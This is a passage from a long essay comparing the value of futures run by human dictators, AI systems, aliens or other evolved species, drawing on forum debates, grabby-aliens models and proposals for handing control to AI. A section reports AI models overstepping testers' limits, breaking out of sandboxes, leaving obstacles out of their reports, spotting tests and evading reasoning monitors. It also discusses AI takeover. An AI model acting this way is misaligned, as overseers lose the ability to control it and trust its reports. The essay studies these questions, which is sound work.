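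This led one commenter to a more hopeful argument for human rule. Power-seeking people often have terrible plans for their surroundings, but few have strong preferences about other galaxies. A dictator's surroundings might be awful, the places his messages easily reach rather better, and most of the universe pretty good. If he made one galaxy in a million into a place worth −10 and let free people settle the others at a value of 0.5, the whole future would still be worth almost exactly 0.5.

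The weak point is the word "lets". Another reader said that an ideally selfish ruler would send machines to every reachable star and store its energy to stay alive as long as physics allows. Nobody else would have any of it, and the future would be worth close to 0. So the value of the future may depend less on how cruel a ruler is than on whether he is willing to give away things he will never see.

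### Does secure power make people better or worse?

In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few*, a 2026 debate on LessWrong, Seth Herd and cousin_it disagreed about how such a ruler would develop. Both would prefer that nobody built superintelligence for now, or that it followed moral values instead of one person's orders. They debated what would happen if neither occurred.

Herd argues that power has corrupted people in the past because they could lose it. A king who might be overthrown and tortured has reasons to be ruthless. Someone with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would be completely safe, and could make everybody rich without giving up anything he would notice. Herd thinks most people wish others more good than ill, and would gradually become better under these conditions. He expects good or even near-optimal results from most of the people likely to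 gain control of such an AI, with a 1–10% chance of a truly horrible result. Davidson makes a more limited version of this point, that selfish people often behave badly to get something, and a ruler who already has everything has less reason to.

Cousin_it thinks history shows the opposite. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time, and cousin_it attributes the difference to how much power he had over each. Herd's supporters could answer that Leopold needed Congolese labour to get rubber, while a ruler with robots would need nobody's labour. Cousin_it anticipates this reply and points out that the early United States didn't need Native Americans for anything either, and that didn't protect them. A ruler rich enough to keep creatures for pleasure could also design new ones he liked better than us.

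Herd hopes that the AI adviser will tell the ruler the truth, but cousin_it expects rulers to insist on an AI that agrees with them, as rulers have always wanted advisers who do. The ruler could then become so isolated that other people hardly seem real to him. One commenter compared him to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and matures only if he asks to.

Herd's point about scarcity seems right, and it weakens many of the historical examples. But the native people of North America were in the way of something their conquerors wanted, and a ruler who wants all the energy in the universe could see everyone else the same way. The answer also depends on where in Herd's range the chance of a horrible ruler falls. Suppose a decent ruler's future is worth 0.5 and a horrible one's is worth −10. The expected value is about 0.4 if the chance of a horrible ruler is 1%, but −0.55 if it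 is 10%. In the second case, an AI that turned the stars into something worthless would be preferable.

Several people on LessWrong thought that a human ruler's mistakes would at least be easier to undo, because humans die and can sometimes be persuaded to change their minds. This was true of every past dictator, but a ruler with superhuman AI advisers would presumably ask them how to live forever and stay in power. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment to evil* doubts that he would remain psychologically human. He might merge the AI's abilities into his own mind and remove whatever let arguments change his values. People would then have the best chance of undoing his mistakes in the first few years, before he had made these changes.

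### Have AI systems stayed kind?

Davidson doubted that the models he praised were a good guide to later ones. Developers were running out of internet text, and he expected a very large share of future training to consist of tasks that a computer can score, such as programming and AI research. This would reward making steady progress, using resources well and avoiding anything the task doesn't strictly require. A model might even come to dislike seeing a clock that showed it was late. An AI that settled space with these drives might not be cruel, but Davidson thought it could use the future for something mostly worthless to humans. Because developers would still include some training in kindness, he expected even this AI to create a lot of value while wasting much of the universe.

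The evidence since he wrote gives his premise mixed support. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a safety report called a system card with each major release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low". The company had become less certain because of incidents it had recently disclosed. Its *Alignment* research page lists an October 2026 report on cases in which Claude models took unintended actions, both in evaluations and in the company's own work.

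Three weeks after the Fable and Mythos card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". When testers removed the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Refusals also matter for human takeover, because a person can only seize the world with AI systems that agree to help.

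According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 overstepped testers' limits in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Most of the tasks could not be completed without overstepping, so the newer model usually accepted failure. It also more often suspected that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

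OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported a similar problem. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its system card for two models released in November 2026. Both did about as well as an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but when reporting on their work, they were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about. The larger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

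This last finding weakens one of Davidson's main reasons for optimism. He expected developers to have an advantage over parents and police because they could see what an AI was thinking. If models learn to hide the important parts of their thinking, that advantage shrinks, and training may start to reward them for looking good, as society does with people.

Suspicion of tests also makes it harder to settle an argument from the LessWrong discussion. One reader said that Claude only plays a nice character, and that a far more capable successor might behave differently once it had absolute power. Another asked whether there was any evidence that Claude would become less nice if someone fooled it into believing it had taken over the world. He added that if a mind plays the same part in every relevant situation, there may be no difference between the part and the mind. Researchers could run that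 experiment, but a model that often suspects a test might stay nice because it didn't believe the story.

None of these reports shows an AI acting from malice, and outsiders have broadly accepted Anthropic's current risk ratings. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reports that METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk assessment but agreed that the risk was low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agreed with the "low" rating for the newest model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, though it lists as a limit of its argument that a model might know it is being tested without anyone noticing. But the risk of catastrophe from today's systems is low partly because they have limited abilities and people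 supervise them closely, so it is little evidence of how a much more capable system would rule.

The record seems to be stronger evidence that the models are uncooperative than that they are unkind. An assistant that ignores a limit or hides an obstacle may just be too focused on finishing its task, which is what Davidson feared from automated training. If so, AI systems may be more likely to seize power than he hoped in early 2025, but no more likely to have cruel goals. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a universe of torment could still prefer such an AI to a human dictator, but someone hoping for a universe full of good lives has less reason to, because an AI focused on completing tasks might never create any.

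Davidson expects this to vary between industries. AI systems that teach or care for people will probably get a lot of training in kindness, while those that do research, engineering or logistics may get only a little. Unfortunately, the research systems are probably better placed to take over. He suggests training an AI programmer in a simulated company with colleagues and customers. Developers would sometimes check how it treated them as well as whether its code worked. This would make the programmer kinder only if it treated simulated colleagues as it would treat real ones, which it might not do if it recognised the simulation.

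## If humanity disappeared, would others make up the loss?

The dictator and the AI in the last comparison both come from Earth. A pandemic, a war or an asteroid could instead leave nobody from Earth to control the future. Other civilisations might eventually use the stars that humans would have used, and the size of the loss would then depend on where aliens rank, although discussions of existential risk often treat such a catastrophe as the loss of the entire future.

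Let s be the share of humanity's potential resources that others would recover. Let q be the average value they would get from those resources, relative to what humanity would have got. Then

$$\text{share of value lost}=1-s\,q$$

The formula covers only the use of the reachable universe. Nobody could make up for the deaths of everyone now alive.

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* lists three possible replacements: a civilisation of other animals, extraterrestrials, and uncontrolled AI that humans had built. It warns that these replacements may do worse than humans on average. If they would do more harm than good, q is negative and the loss is more than 100%.

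### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) infers from how early humans appeared that other civilisations exist. Life on Earth had to pass several steps to develop technology, and some were probably so hard that they would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n hard steps, the chance of completing them all within time T is proportional to Tⁿ.

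The paper's middle estimate is six hard steps (n = 6), so a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 2⁶ = 64 times the chance of producing advanced life. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times as long, so most advanced life should appear in the very distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of it should arrive after today, unless there are both fewer than three hard steps and no planets that stay habitable for more than 50 billion years.

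A deadline would explain why we appeared so early in the universe's history. Suppose that some civilisations, which Hanson calls "grabby", expand fast, keep whatever they take, and prevent others like us from arising there. Once they have filled the universe, it is too late for a new civilisation like ours to evolve, so any such civilisation must appear early, before that happens.

If grabby civilisations spread slowly and visibly changed their territory, we would probably see regions that look much larger than the full Moon. But if they spread at close to the speed of light, the light from their territory would reach us only shortly before they did. Astronomers see no such regions, so the paper concludes that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

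On these assumptions, they already control 40–50% of the universe, and our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Suppose humans set out now at half the speed of light and met an equally fast neighbour after 500 million years. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the neighbour's border is about 500 million light-years away today. Humans would get a sphere with a radius of 250 million light-years, which contains about 130,000 galaxies at the density the paper uses.

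The inference is indirect, and there are other explanations for our early date. Planets around small, long-lived stars may be uninhabitable because of violent flares or the early loss of their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues answer that this assumes advanced life can arise only in ways much like ours. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the empty-looking sky counts against conspicuous civilisations but doesn't rule out machines that spread quietly. Hanson and colleagues accept that we may have missed subtle changes. If we have, we can't infer the aliens' speed from the sky, and they may be slower.

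In *What Is At Stake?*, Hanson concludes that much of the future's value doesn't depend on humans. Humans can affect what their descendants experience in the billion years or so before contact, and they may influence the mix of civilisations that follows. He still considers this an astronomical amount of value. A reader asked him for a more useful number, the share of the space humans could settle that nobody else ever would.

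### How much would others recover?

Riché's best guess in 2025 was that other civilisations would recover at least 84% of the resources that humanity would have taken. He started from two earlier models of how common space-faring civilisations are, a cautious one by Lukas Finnveden (2019) and one by Tristan Cook (2022), which he prefers. The share recovered depends on the density of civilisations, so Riché averaged it over the possible densities, giving more weight to those at which human choices matter more.

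The weights depend on which theory of rational choice you accept. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes, while evidential decision theory also counts what the choice is evidence for. If the universe is large enough to contain exact copies of you, your decision to help prevent a pandemic is evidence that they will do the same. An evidential theorist therefore also counts the results of your copies' decisions.

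Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that the universe is equally likely to be empty or crowded. In the empty universe, humanity would get 1 unit of resources, and nobody else would recover any of it. In the crowded one, humanity would get only 0.1 units, and others would recover 95% of that. If we weight each universe by what humanity stands to gain there, then

$$s=\frac{1\times 0+0.1\times 0.95}{1+0.1}\approx 9\%$$

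Now suppose that the crowded universe contains a hundred times as many copies of us. Evidential decision theory multiplies its weight by 100, so

$$s=\frac{1\times 0+10\times 0.95}{1+10}\approx 86\%$$

Riché's actual estimates jump in the same way:

| Decision theory | Using Finnveden's model | Using Cook's model |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | At most 1% | At most 50% |
| Evidential, counting only exact copies | 64% | 84% |

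The 84% is approximate because he got it by measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs. He also suggests a speculative correction for stars that would burn out before anyone else arrived, which lowers the figure to about 79%.

Riché argues that people who are unsure which decision theory is right may end up following the evidential one, because it multiplies the stakes by an enormous number of copies. This seems too quick, since the same argument could favor any theory that implied higher stakes. But rejecting evidential decision theory doesn't necessarily undermine his estimate. Some people think our existence is itself evidence for a universe with many observers like us, and this view gives crowded universes much the same extra weight.

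### Would others use the resources as well as we would?

Extinction is a small loss only if q is high too. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* describes two hypotheses. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that space-faring civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity creates one. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that humanity's civilisation would produce about as much value as the others. Riché supports the second by appealing to his mediocrity principle and to traits he expects the founders of different civilisations to share.

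If q is 1 and s is 0.84, extinction loses only 16% of the value. Riché thinks people who care most about the long-run future might then put less effort into preventing extinction and more into ensuring that a surviving humanity has aligned AI. However, *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* points out that work to prevent extinction often also prevents lesser catastrophes, which could set back a surviving civilisation. Some of that work would therefore be worthwhile even if both hypotheses were true.

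In March 2025, Riché asked for objections in a written symposium during the Effective Altruism Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*. One participant found saturation plausible but similarity implausible, because people have some control over what future humans do and none over what aliens do. Riché replied that his hypothesis compares the average value of the two futures, not how much anyone can change them. The participant denied misunderstanding him and repeated that human futures vary widely and that people can steer towards the better ones.

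They seem to have been discussing different quantities. If two farms have the same expected harvest and you own one of them, a flood on either would destroy the same amount of grain, but it makes sense to work on your own because it is the only one you can improve. Similarly, the loss from extinction depends on how the average value of our future compares with that of the future others would create, while the benefit of steering our future depends on how much we can raise its average value.

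The two quantities are connected, because successful steering raises our average. Another participant asked whether the alien future should resemble the human future we are heading for or the better one we could reach if everybody worked on it. If the human average rose from 0.1 to 0.2 while the alien average stayed at 0.1, q would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the loss would rise from 16% to 58%. Riché thought this mattered little as long as human efforts changed the average by less than about 1%. He granted that the change could be much larger if, for example, we were choosing the values of the first superintelligence. But aliens presumably have reformers too, so being able to steer doesn't by itself put humans above average.

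The table shows how much of the future's value extinction would destroy for different values of s and q.

| Share that others recover (s) | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 97.5% |
| 64% | 36% | 68% | 97% |
| 84% | 16% | 58% | 96% |

If aliens would do only a twentieth as well as humans, the number of our stars they take hardly matters. Greenblatt's guess that aliens would keep 50–90% of the value gives a loss of 24–58% when s is 0.84. Soares's odds give an illustrative alien score of only 0.057, and some of our stars would go to misaligned AIs that had replaced their alien makers. Soares puts the odds of conquest by aliens and by their AIs at 5 to 3, which lowers the average score to about 0.036. The loss from extinction would then be 97% of what humans with aligned superintelligence could achieve.

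High values of s and q would also make gambles with extinction more attractive. Suppose people can choose between a guaranteed future worth 0.5 and a gamble with a 40% chance of the best future and a 60% chance of extinction. If nobody replaces humanity, the gamble is worth 0.4. If others would recover 84% of the resources and use them at a value of 0.25, the gamble is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.21 ≈ 0.53, more than the guarantee. However, it would still risk the lives of people alive today.

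### Would the stars around Earth stay empty?

Soares thinks a lot depends on Earth even if friendly aliens exist, because they are so far away. People who share this view say that the stars within about 250 million light-years of Earth would go to waste without a good successor from Earth. This region is about the size of the human territory in the example above.

In Hanson's model, however, the sphere would not stay empty forever. If nobody left Earth, the neighbour in the example would keep expanding. It would enter the sphere after 500 million years, reach Earth after about a billion, and reach the far side after about 1.5 billion. Many stars will still be shining then, since the Sun's total lifetime is about 10 billion years and most stars last longer. The stars would go unused permanently only if the aliens stopped expanding or were so far away that the expansion of the universe kept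 them from arriving.

Soares would consider human extinction a huge loss even if aliens settled the stars, because he has a low opinion of aliens. How far away aliens are matters more to somebody who thinks they would do nearly as well as humans. For that person, extinction mostly delays the use of these stars by up to a billion years if Hanson is right, but wastes them if no aliens ever come.

### Another intelligent species on Earth

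A replacement might also evolve on Earth. Hanson and colleagues estimate that Earth will remain habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years. After an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, it took only 66 million years for humans to evolve from earlier mammals. Apes and other clever animals would have a head start if a disease killed only humans.

Whether they would succeed depends on whether the last stretch of our own evolution was a hard step. If technological intelligence takes an average of τ billion years to evolve from animals like today's, the chance that it happens in time is roughly

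$$1-e^{-1.1/\tau}$$

This probability is almost 100% if τ is 0.1, but only about 10% if τ is 10. We can infer little about τ from our own success, because we could only be here if evolution had succeeded in time. A new species might also struggle to industrialise after humans had burned the most accessible coal and oil.

Other mammals already care for their young, and many respond to each other's distress. A civilisation descended from them would therefore probably resemble ours more than an alien one would. Let e be the chance that such a species spreads into space, and r the relative value of its future. If we ignore the delay, the loss becomes

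$$1-\bigl[e\,r+(1-e)\,s\,q\bigr]$$

With e at 0.5, r at 0.8, s at 0.84 and q at 0.05, the loss is 58%, compared with 96% if no other species on Earth could replace us. The delay would make little difference if a replacement evolved quickly. In the earlier example, a species that set out 50 million years after humans would have would still travel about 237 million light-years before meeting the aliens, compared with 250 million for humans. People who expect little from aliens therefore have a good reason to distinguish a catastrophe that kills only humans from one that sterilises the planet.

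### Why extinction by AI may be worse

An AI that killed everyone and then collapsed would leave the stars for others, much as a pandemic would. An AI that expanded would use them itself. It would count as grabby in Hanson's model, because that model makes no assumption about a civilisation's values. During the symposium, somebody asked Riché whether letting a misaligned AI loose was fairly similar to letting other civilisations take over. It is similar if the AI would do about as well as they would. If the AI's future is worth m relative to ours, the loss is 1 − m, and it is worse than an extinction that leaves room for others whenever

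$$m<s\,q$$

| Estimates used | Loss if others can take the stars | Loss if a misaligned AI takes them |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's, with s = 0.84 | 24–58% | 70–90% |
| Greenblatt's, with s = 0.01 | More than 99% | 70–90% |
| Soares's odds, with s = 0.84 | 97% | 99.9% |

By Greenblatt's figures, an AI takeover is worse than a pandemic that kills everyone if the universe is crowded with aliens, but better if it is nearly empty, because using the stars poorly is better than not using them. By Soares's odds, nearly all of the future's value is lost either way.

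An expanding AI could also harm civilisations that don't exist yet. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, Soares fears a wasteland reaching to the borders that distant alien superintelligences can defend. Any species in that region too young to defend itself, on Earth or another planet, would lose its future too. Humans could take the same territory and still leave such species alone.

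So far q has compared others with humans who go on to use the stars well, but humanity might survive a pandemic only to build a misaligned AI later. Suppose humans have a 10% chance of building an aligned superintelligence, worth 1, and a 90% chance of building a misaligned one, worth 0.001. Their future is then worth about 0.1 on average. Others would make about 0.03 from the same resources (0.84 × 0.036), so an extinction before anyone built the AI would lose about 70% of the value instead of 97%. If the chance of alignment were only 3%, almost nothing would be lost. But if alignment is that unlikely, not building the AI is a much better option than extinction. On the same illustrative scores, humans without superintelligence are worth 0.125, even allowing for the risk of conquest, which is about four times what others would make from the same resources.

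## Where does the line between promising and unpromising successors lie?

Somebody deciding whether to hand over control needs to know which successors are good enough, as well as how they rank. We could draw that line by kind of mind, for example with every human on one side and every octopus on the other. Or we could draw it by properties, such as how a mind treats strangers, in which case some octopuses might pass and some humans might fail. The line also depends on what would happen if people turned down every candidate.

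### Drawing the line around humans

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants the model to have. Hatfield-Dodds shared it on LessWrong in *Claude's new constitution*, where readers debated whether developers should train an AI to be good or just to follow instructions. One of them, habryka, who works on existential risk from AI, thought Anthropic's approach had almost no chance of producing a Claude that would steer humanity towards a glorious future.

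Another reader tested this with several examples. In one, developers upload a random person's brain and use crude training tricks to raise its IQ and working memory. Habryka expected the result to be pretty great if they chose a reasonable method. A person already has human preferences, and these survive the upgrade, even though developers can inspect and steer them even less than Claude's. He called Claude "a bizarre alien mind" and thought that nobody was on track to make it reach the conclusions humans would reach after thinking for thousands of years. He expected no better from a creature found in space and made vastly intelligent by extreme selection.

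The questioner then asked about dolphins, octopuses and chimpanzees. Habryka's best guess was that dolphins and chimpanzees would both be quite bad successors, and he was about 75% confident that humans wouldn't be very happy with the world these animals would consider best. A dolphin probably has no preferences about how to become smarter or which changes to its mind are safe, and he thought such preferences determine what a mind becomes as it grows.

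The questioner summarized habryka's position as saying that humans would end up with similar values despite their diversity, Claude and aliens almost certainly wouldn't, and dolphins and chimpanzees might or might not. The claim about humans is doubtful, because MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to expect people to disagree even after reflection. But habryka also made an argument that doesn't require people to agree.

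### Sharing with people who weren't chosen

Habryka thinks a person who became all-powerful through uploading would usually have good game-theoretic reasons to share the future with everyone who could have been chosen instead. Here is a simple version. Suppose developers will upload one of 100 people, picked by lot, and that person will control everything. Suppose also that each person's satisfaction grows with the square root of their resources. Keeping everything is worth 1 to the winner, so a place in the lottery is worth

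$$\tfrac{1}{100}\times\sqrt{1}=0.01$$

If the winner shared everything equally, each of the 100 would get

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100}}=0.1$$

All 100 would therefore agree beforehand to share. But the winner could break the agreement, and nobody would be strong enough to object. Part of Habryka's answer is that the same considerations gave people deep instincts about justice and fairness, which he thinks have a decent chance of growing into real care for others. Most people in past civilisations chose to live good lives and look after their families, and he blames scarcity for much of the harm they did. He also draws on his own experience. Others have entrusted him with money and influence, and he feels that he should use them for humanity's values and not only his own.

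This argument gives the winner a reason to share with whoever they think could have won instead, which is not quite the same group as the human species. An octopus from an octopus civilisation would have the same reason to share with other octopuses, and Claude might have it towards other AI systems that developers could have trained instead, but neither would owe humans anything under the bargain. The argument also gives little reason to expect a human who seizes power to share, because nobody drew lots and he may not believe that his victims could have been in his place.

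A third reader ranked minds by how well they would do if they rapidly made themselves superintelligent:

1. a very careful humanity
2. the best and most careful human
3. a random philosophy professor
4. a random human
5. an octopus or chimpanzee civilisation that had somehow become wise enough not to kill itself with AI
6. a single octopus or chimpanzee
7. Claude

The reader saw no single line between promising and unpromising successors. Each step down the ranking brought a real loss, except perhaps the first, and successors of the same kind varied a lot. The reader was unsure how far the value falls. An advanced octopus civilisation might keep a vast nature reserve for humans if it gave special weight to beings that already existed. Otherwise, humans would have to compete for resources with every more interesting creature the octopuses could design. The reader guessed that perhaps 1% of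 individuals from social species are enduringly nice to existing beings. The reserve would matter enormously to the people in it but add almost nothing to the value of the reachable universe.

Others in the discussion under *Claude's new constitution* would have put Claude higher. One said most people are less virtuous than Claude. Another trusted Claude's basic decency more than that of a well-known AI executive, but wouldn't give either unlimited power.

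### Minds in the same position as ours

Greenblatt counts aliens as promising successors, and he is also fairly relaxed about dogs made as intelligent as humans. One reason is that he sees both as being in a somewhat similar position to ours, so we should roughly be fine with swapping places with them. The other is that he gives less weight to the parts of his values that depend on accidents of how life evolved.

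For example, people may find grassy hills beautiful because their ancestors did well in such places. A species from a frozen moon might instead find blue ice beautiful and cover its planets in it. If that species inherits the galaxy, someone who wants the hills loses a lot, while someone who cares about beauty in general and regards the taste for hills as an accident loses little. Greenblatt and habryka therefore disagree about aliens partly because they weigh human peculiarities differently, not only because their predictions differ.

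Greenblatt says that these intuitions apply somewhat less to AI. He imagines a system that spends the equivalent of 100 million years predicting the next word of poor-quality text. (By his calculation, training on 100 trillion words or parts of words, at one a second, would take about 3 million years.) Developers then select the system for results, including results it gets by tricking them. He expects the typical case to be somewhat better than this. Barnett replies that evolution, culture and childhood also reward deception. He suspects that many people, if made dictator of the world, would not do what they had said they would.

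Barnett's reply makes AI systems look more like us, but they also differ from aliens in that developers choose which AI to build. Developers can therefore look for a better candidate before they consider swapping places with the one they have.

### Would it do the same for us?

In his 2018 essay on unaligned AI, Christiano makes the most developed attempt to draw the line by a property of the successor. He starts from the golden rule, so he would hesitate to let the people of Earth ruin the people of Alpha Centauri, for many of the same reasons he wouldn't want one country to ruin another. If an AI came from exactly the same range of possible civilisations as ours, he would find the case for being generous to it extremely compelling.

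He then describes a way of making such an AI, which he admits is implausible and "completely insane":

1. Simulate a planet like Earth, and keep restarting until evolution produces a civilisation with human-level intelligence.
2. Before that civilisation catches up with ours, work out what it would do if it could hand control to a simulated civilisation of its own. Would it do so rather than accept a 10% risk of extinction?
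3. If it would, show it the real world and hand over control. If it wouldn't, try again with another one.

The simulated people might run a thousand times faster than we do, so they could soon overtake us. They would also be safer, because no ecological disaster could kill them and they would think nearly as fast as any AI they built.

If every civilisation handed over to the first one it simulated, each would lose its own universe and gain another. Christiano thinks this exchange is much better for everyone than each taking a 10% risk of extinction. But a selfish civilisation would accept another's universe and keep its own. The second step prevents this, because generous civilisations then hand over only to each other. If one civilisation in ten is generous, the search takes ten times as many simulations.

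There is a selfish reason to be generous too. We can't tell whether we are the ones running the simulation or the ones inside it. Let p be the chance that we are inside. Suppose that simulated people get a universe worth 1 if they are willing to hand over and nothing if they aren't. If we are outside, we get 0.9 by taking our chances and v by handing over. Being willing to hand over is then better if

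$$p+(1-p)\,v>0.9\,(1-p)$$

If v is 0.5, p has to be above about 29%. Even if we saw no value in what the others would do, p would only have to be above about 47%. This assumes that whoever runs the simulation can judge our intentions accurately, and Christiano isn't sure they could.

### Two problems with the test

The test refers to itself, because a civilisation passes if it would hand control only to civilisations that also pass. One commenter pointed out that a civilisation willing to hand control to anybody is no use, because giving it control is equivalent to giving control to a random civilisation. The commenter thought it should be possible to make this circular definition precise, but that doing so would take some mathematical machinery.

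The same commenter suggested thinking of civilisations as points in a network. Each one may solve alignment, go extinct or pass control to another, and the aim is for control to end up somewhere good. Suppose every generous civilisation has a 20% chance of solving alignment, a 10% chance of extinction and a 70% chance of handing over to another generous one. Control eventually reaches an aligned AI with probability

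$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.1}\approx 67\%$$

If civilisations sometimes misjudge each other, so that 20 of those 70 percentage points go to selfish ones that create nothing of value, the chance of success falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2), or 40%.

Misjudgements seem likely because the test requires a difficult prediction. If we simulated a civilisation perfectly, it would use less computing power than we do, and any civilisation it simulated would use less still, so control could pass only to smaller and smaller civilisations. We would therefore have to predict what the simulated people would do without running everything they would run. The commenter thought making this prediction might be as hard as alignment, since anyone who could predict an alien society that well could perhaps use the same knowledge to align an AI.

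Christiano thought it would be easier. The simulators could show people fake results from an expensive experiment, because simulating someone who believes a result takes little more computation than simulating that person without the belief. They could also put groups in many different situations, and ask some of the aliens to explain how their society makes decisions. But the aliens might notice that they were in a simulation and behave well until they got out. This objection has become more serious since 2018, because recent AI models already identify situations as likely tests.

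The thought experiment in *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* selects for fairness towards other civilisations, which is only part of what a good successor needs. The Babyeaters keep their agreements, so they might pass honestly and then fill our galaxies with nurseries of screaming children. The paper therefore seems to overstate what passing shows in describing the test as a way to determine which civilisations are morally valuable.

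Christiano could reply that a fair exchange has a second benefit. In the discussion, a reader distinguished successors that are directly good, because we approve of what they do here, from those that are indirectly good, because handing over to them leads others elsewhere to give control to beings like us. Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about the indirect kind. On that view, the Babyeaters might be acceptable if enough of our counterparts received universes in return. But this depends on a very speculative trade between civilisations that never meet, and the Babyeaters' children would suffer whether or not the trade worked.

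Another reader proposed asking whether we could imagine wanting what a successor wants if only inessential facts about us were different, rather than whether we want it now. A love of blue ice would pass, since we might have evolved somewhere colder, but a love of torture presumably wouldn't. The reader admitted to having no good answer about which facts are essential, and most of the disagreement would be about that.

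Christiano calls an AI "aligned" if it is trying to do what its operator wants. A generous alien civilisation wouldn't be aligned in this sense, because it isn't trying to do what we want, even if we would like the result. Some commenters thought that he had only described alignment under another name, because any successor he would trust must share our values at some level. They are partly right, but they are using "aligned" more broadly than he does.

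### Keeping the option to decide later

Christiano thinks that if any unaligned AI would be a good successor, lots of them probably would. His tentative guess in 2018 was that this possibility recovers 25% of the value people expect to lose by building an unaligned AI, though more thought could change the figure to 0% or to more than 90%. He still strongly prefers aligned AI, because it keeps people's options open.

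We can put a number on the advantage. Suppose that humans with aligned AI are considering a successor with a 60% chance of being worth 1 and a 40% chance of being worth nothing, and that human rule is worth 0.5. Handing over immediately is worth 0.6. If people first find out which kind of successor it is, they can hand over to the good kind and keep control otherwise, which is worth

$$0.6\times 1+0.4\times 0.5=0.8$$

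The extra 0.2 is the value of keeping the option open. It disappears if finding out carries a 25% risk of losing everything, since 0.75 × 0.8 is 0.6.

In a related argument, MacAskill told Wiblin that people shouldn't aim for a particular utopia, because they don't know enough about the best future, and locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent before anyone notices them. Handing over to an AI with fixed values would be one way to lock in those guesses.

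Human control can also close off options. People might lock in harmful institutions, or gradually lose control without choosing a successor. But humans who stay in charge can still hand over control later, whereas a superintelligent successor would have to agree to give it back.

### A worthy successor or a wiser civilisation?

Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity, uses the term "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence that deserves to steer the future. He contrasts this with an "eternal hominid kingdom". He therefore draws the line by a successor's properties, and being human is not an advantage in itself. It is hard to decide which properties make a successor worthy, and he has asked a series of AI and policy thinkers.

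According to The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the successor should be a wiser civilisation rather than a single entity. In his view, people would use AI as a tool to become clearer thinkers and better philosophers, and it would not replace humanity.

Greenblatt's preferred handover is similar, though it ends with successors further from present humans. He would have people decide which slightly smarter beings to trust, after thinking for as long as it helps. Those beings would then do the same, and so on. Each generation would judge only minds slightly smarter than its own, whereas choosing a superintelligence today means judging a mind far beyond ours. Small errors could still accumulate. If each step preserved 99% of what mattered, a hundred steps would preserve only about 37%.

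### The case for handing over to AI that can change its mind

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, provided that they think carefully about ethics and revise their values when they find good arguments. He wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, but it gives his personal view.

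Like Davidson, he thinks AI could be more virtuous than people, although he says today's models aren't coherent enough to run a country. AI could also be cleverer, and fast enough to deal with threats that develop too quickly for any human to decide what to do.

His main reason is that he expects humans to waste nearly all of the future's possible value. He guesses that a future guided by a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of one guided by the correct view, and that a future nobody steered by any moral view would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. He expects the unsteered future if people don't hand over control, so by his estimates humans would achieve less than 1% of the possible value.

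An example from population ethics shows how he gets such large losses. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing, while the critical-level view counts an extra life as good only if its wellbeing is above a certain level. If the most efficient way to create wellbeing is to create huge numbers of barely happy people, the critical-level view's ideal future might be worth about 1% of the maximum on the total view, and the total view's ideal future might be worse than nothing on the critical-level view. Philosophers who have spent their careers on the problem still disagree about which view is right, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts that the public would follow the answer even if an AI found it.

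If there is no correct answer, he would have AI act like a parliament. Suppose that after ideal reflection 50% of people would hold the first theory, 20% the second, and 30% a view that gives priority to particular people over merely possible ones. The AI would give the three views seats in those proportions and look for a future that ranks highly under all three.

He sets six conditions for a handover:

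| Condition | What people should see first |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, from its behaviour when it could get away with worse or from inspection of its network |
| Philosophical ability | Real interest in moral truth, and philosophical work that experts consider better than the best humans' |
| No lock-in | Willingness to keep revising its values |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
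| Intelligence | Enough ability for each decision, and immense superiority before it takes most of them |
| Testing | Good decisions in smaller matters first, such as running a company |

He acknowledges that current models fail at least the fourth condition. The third and fourth may also conflict, because a mind with one definite goal will usually resist changes to that goal. An AI could satisfy both if its goal were to find out what is right and do it. Developers would then have to check that it had that goal and wasn't just good at philosophy.

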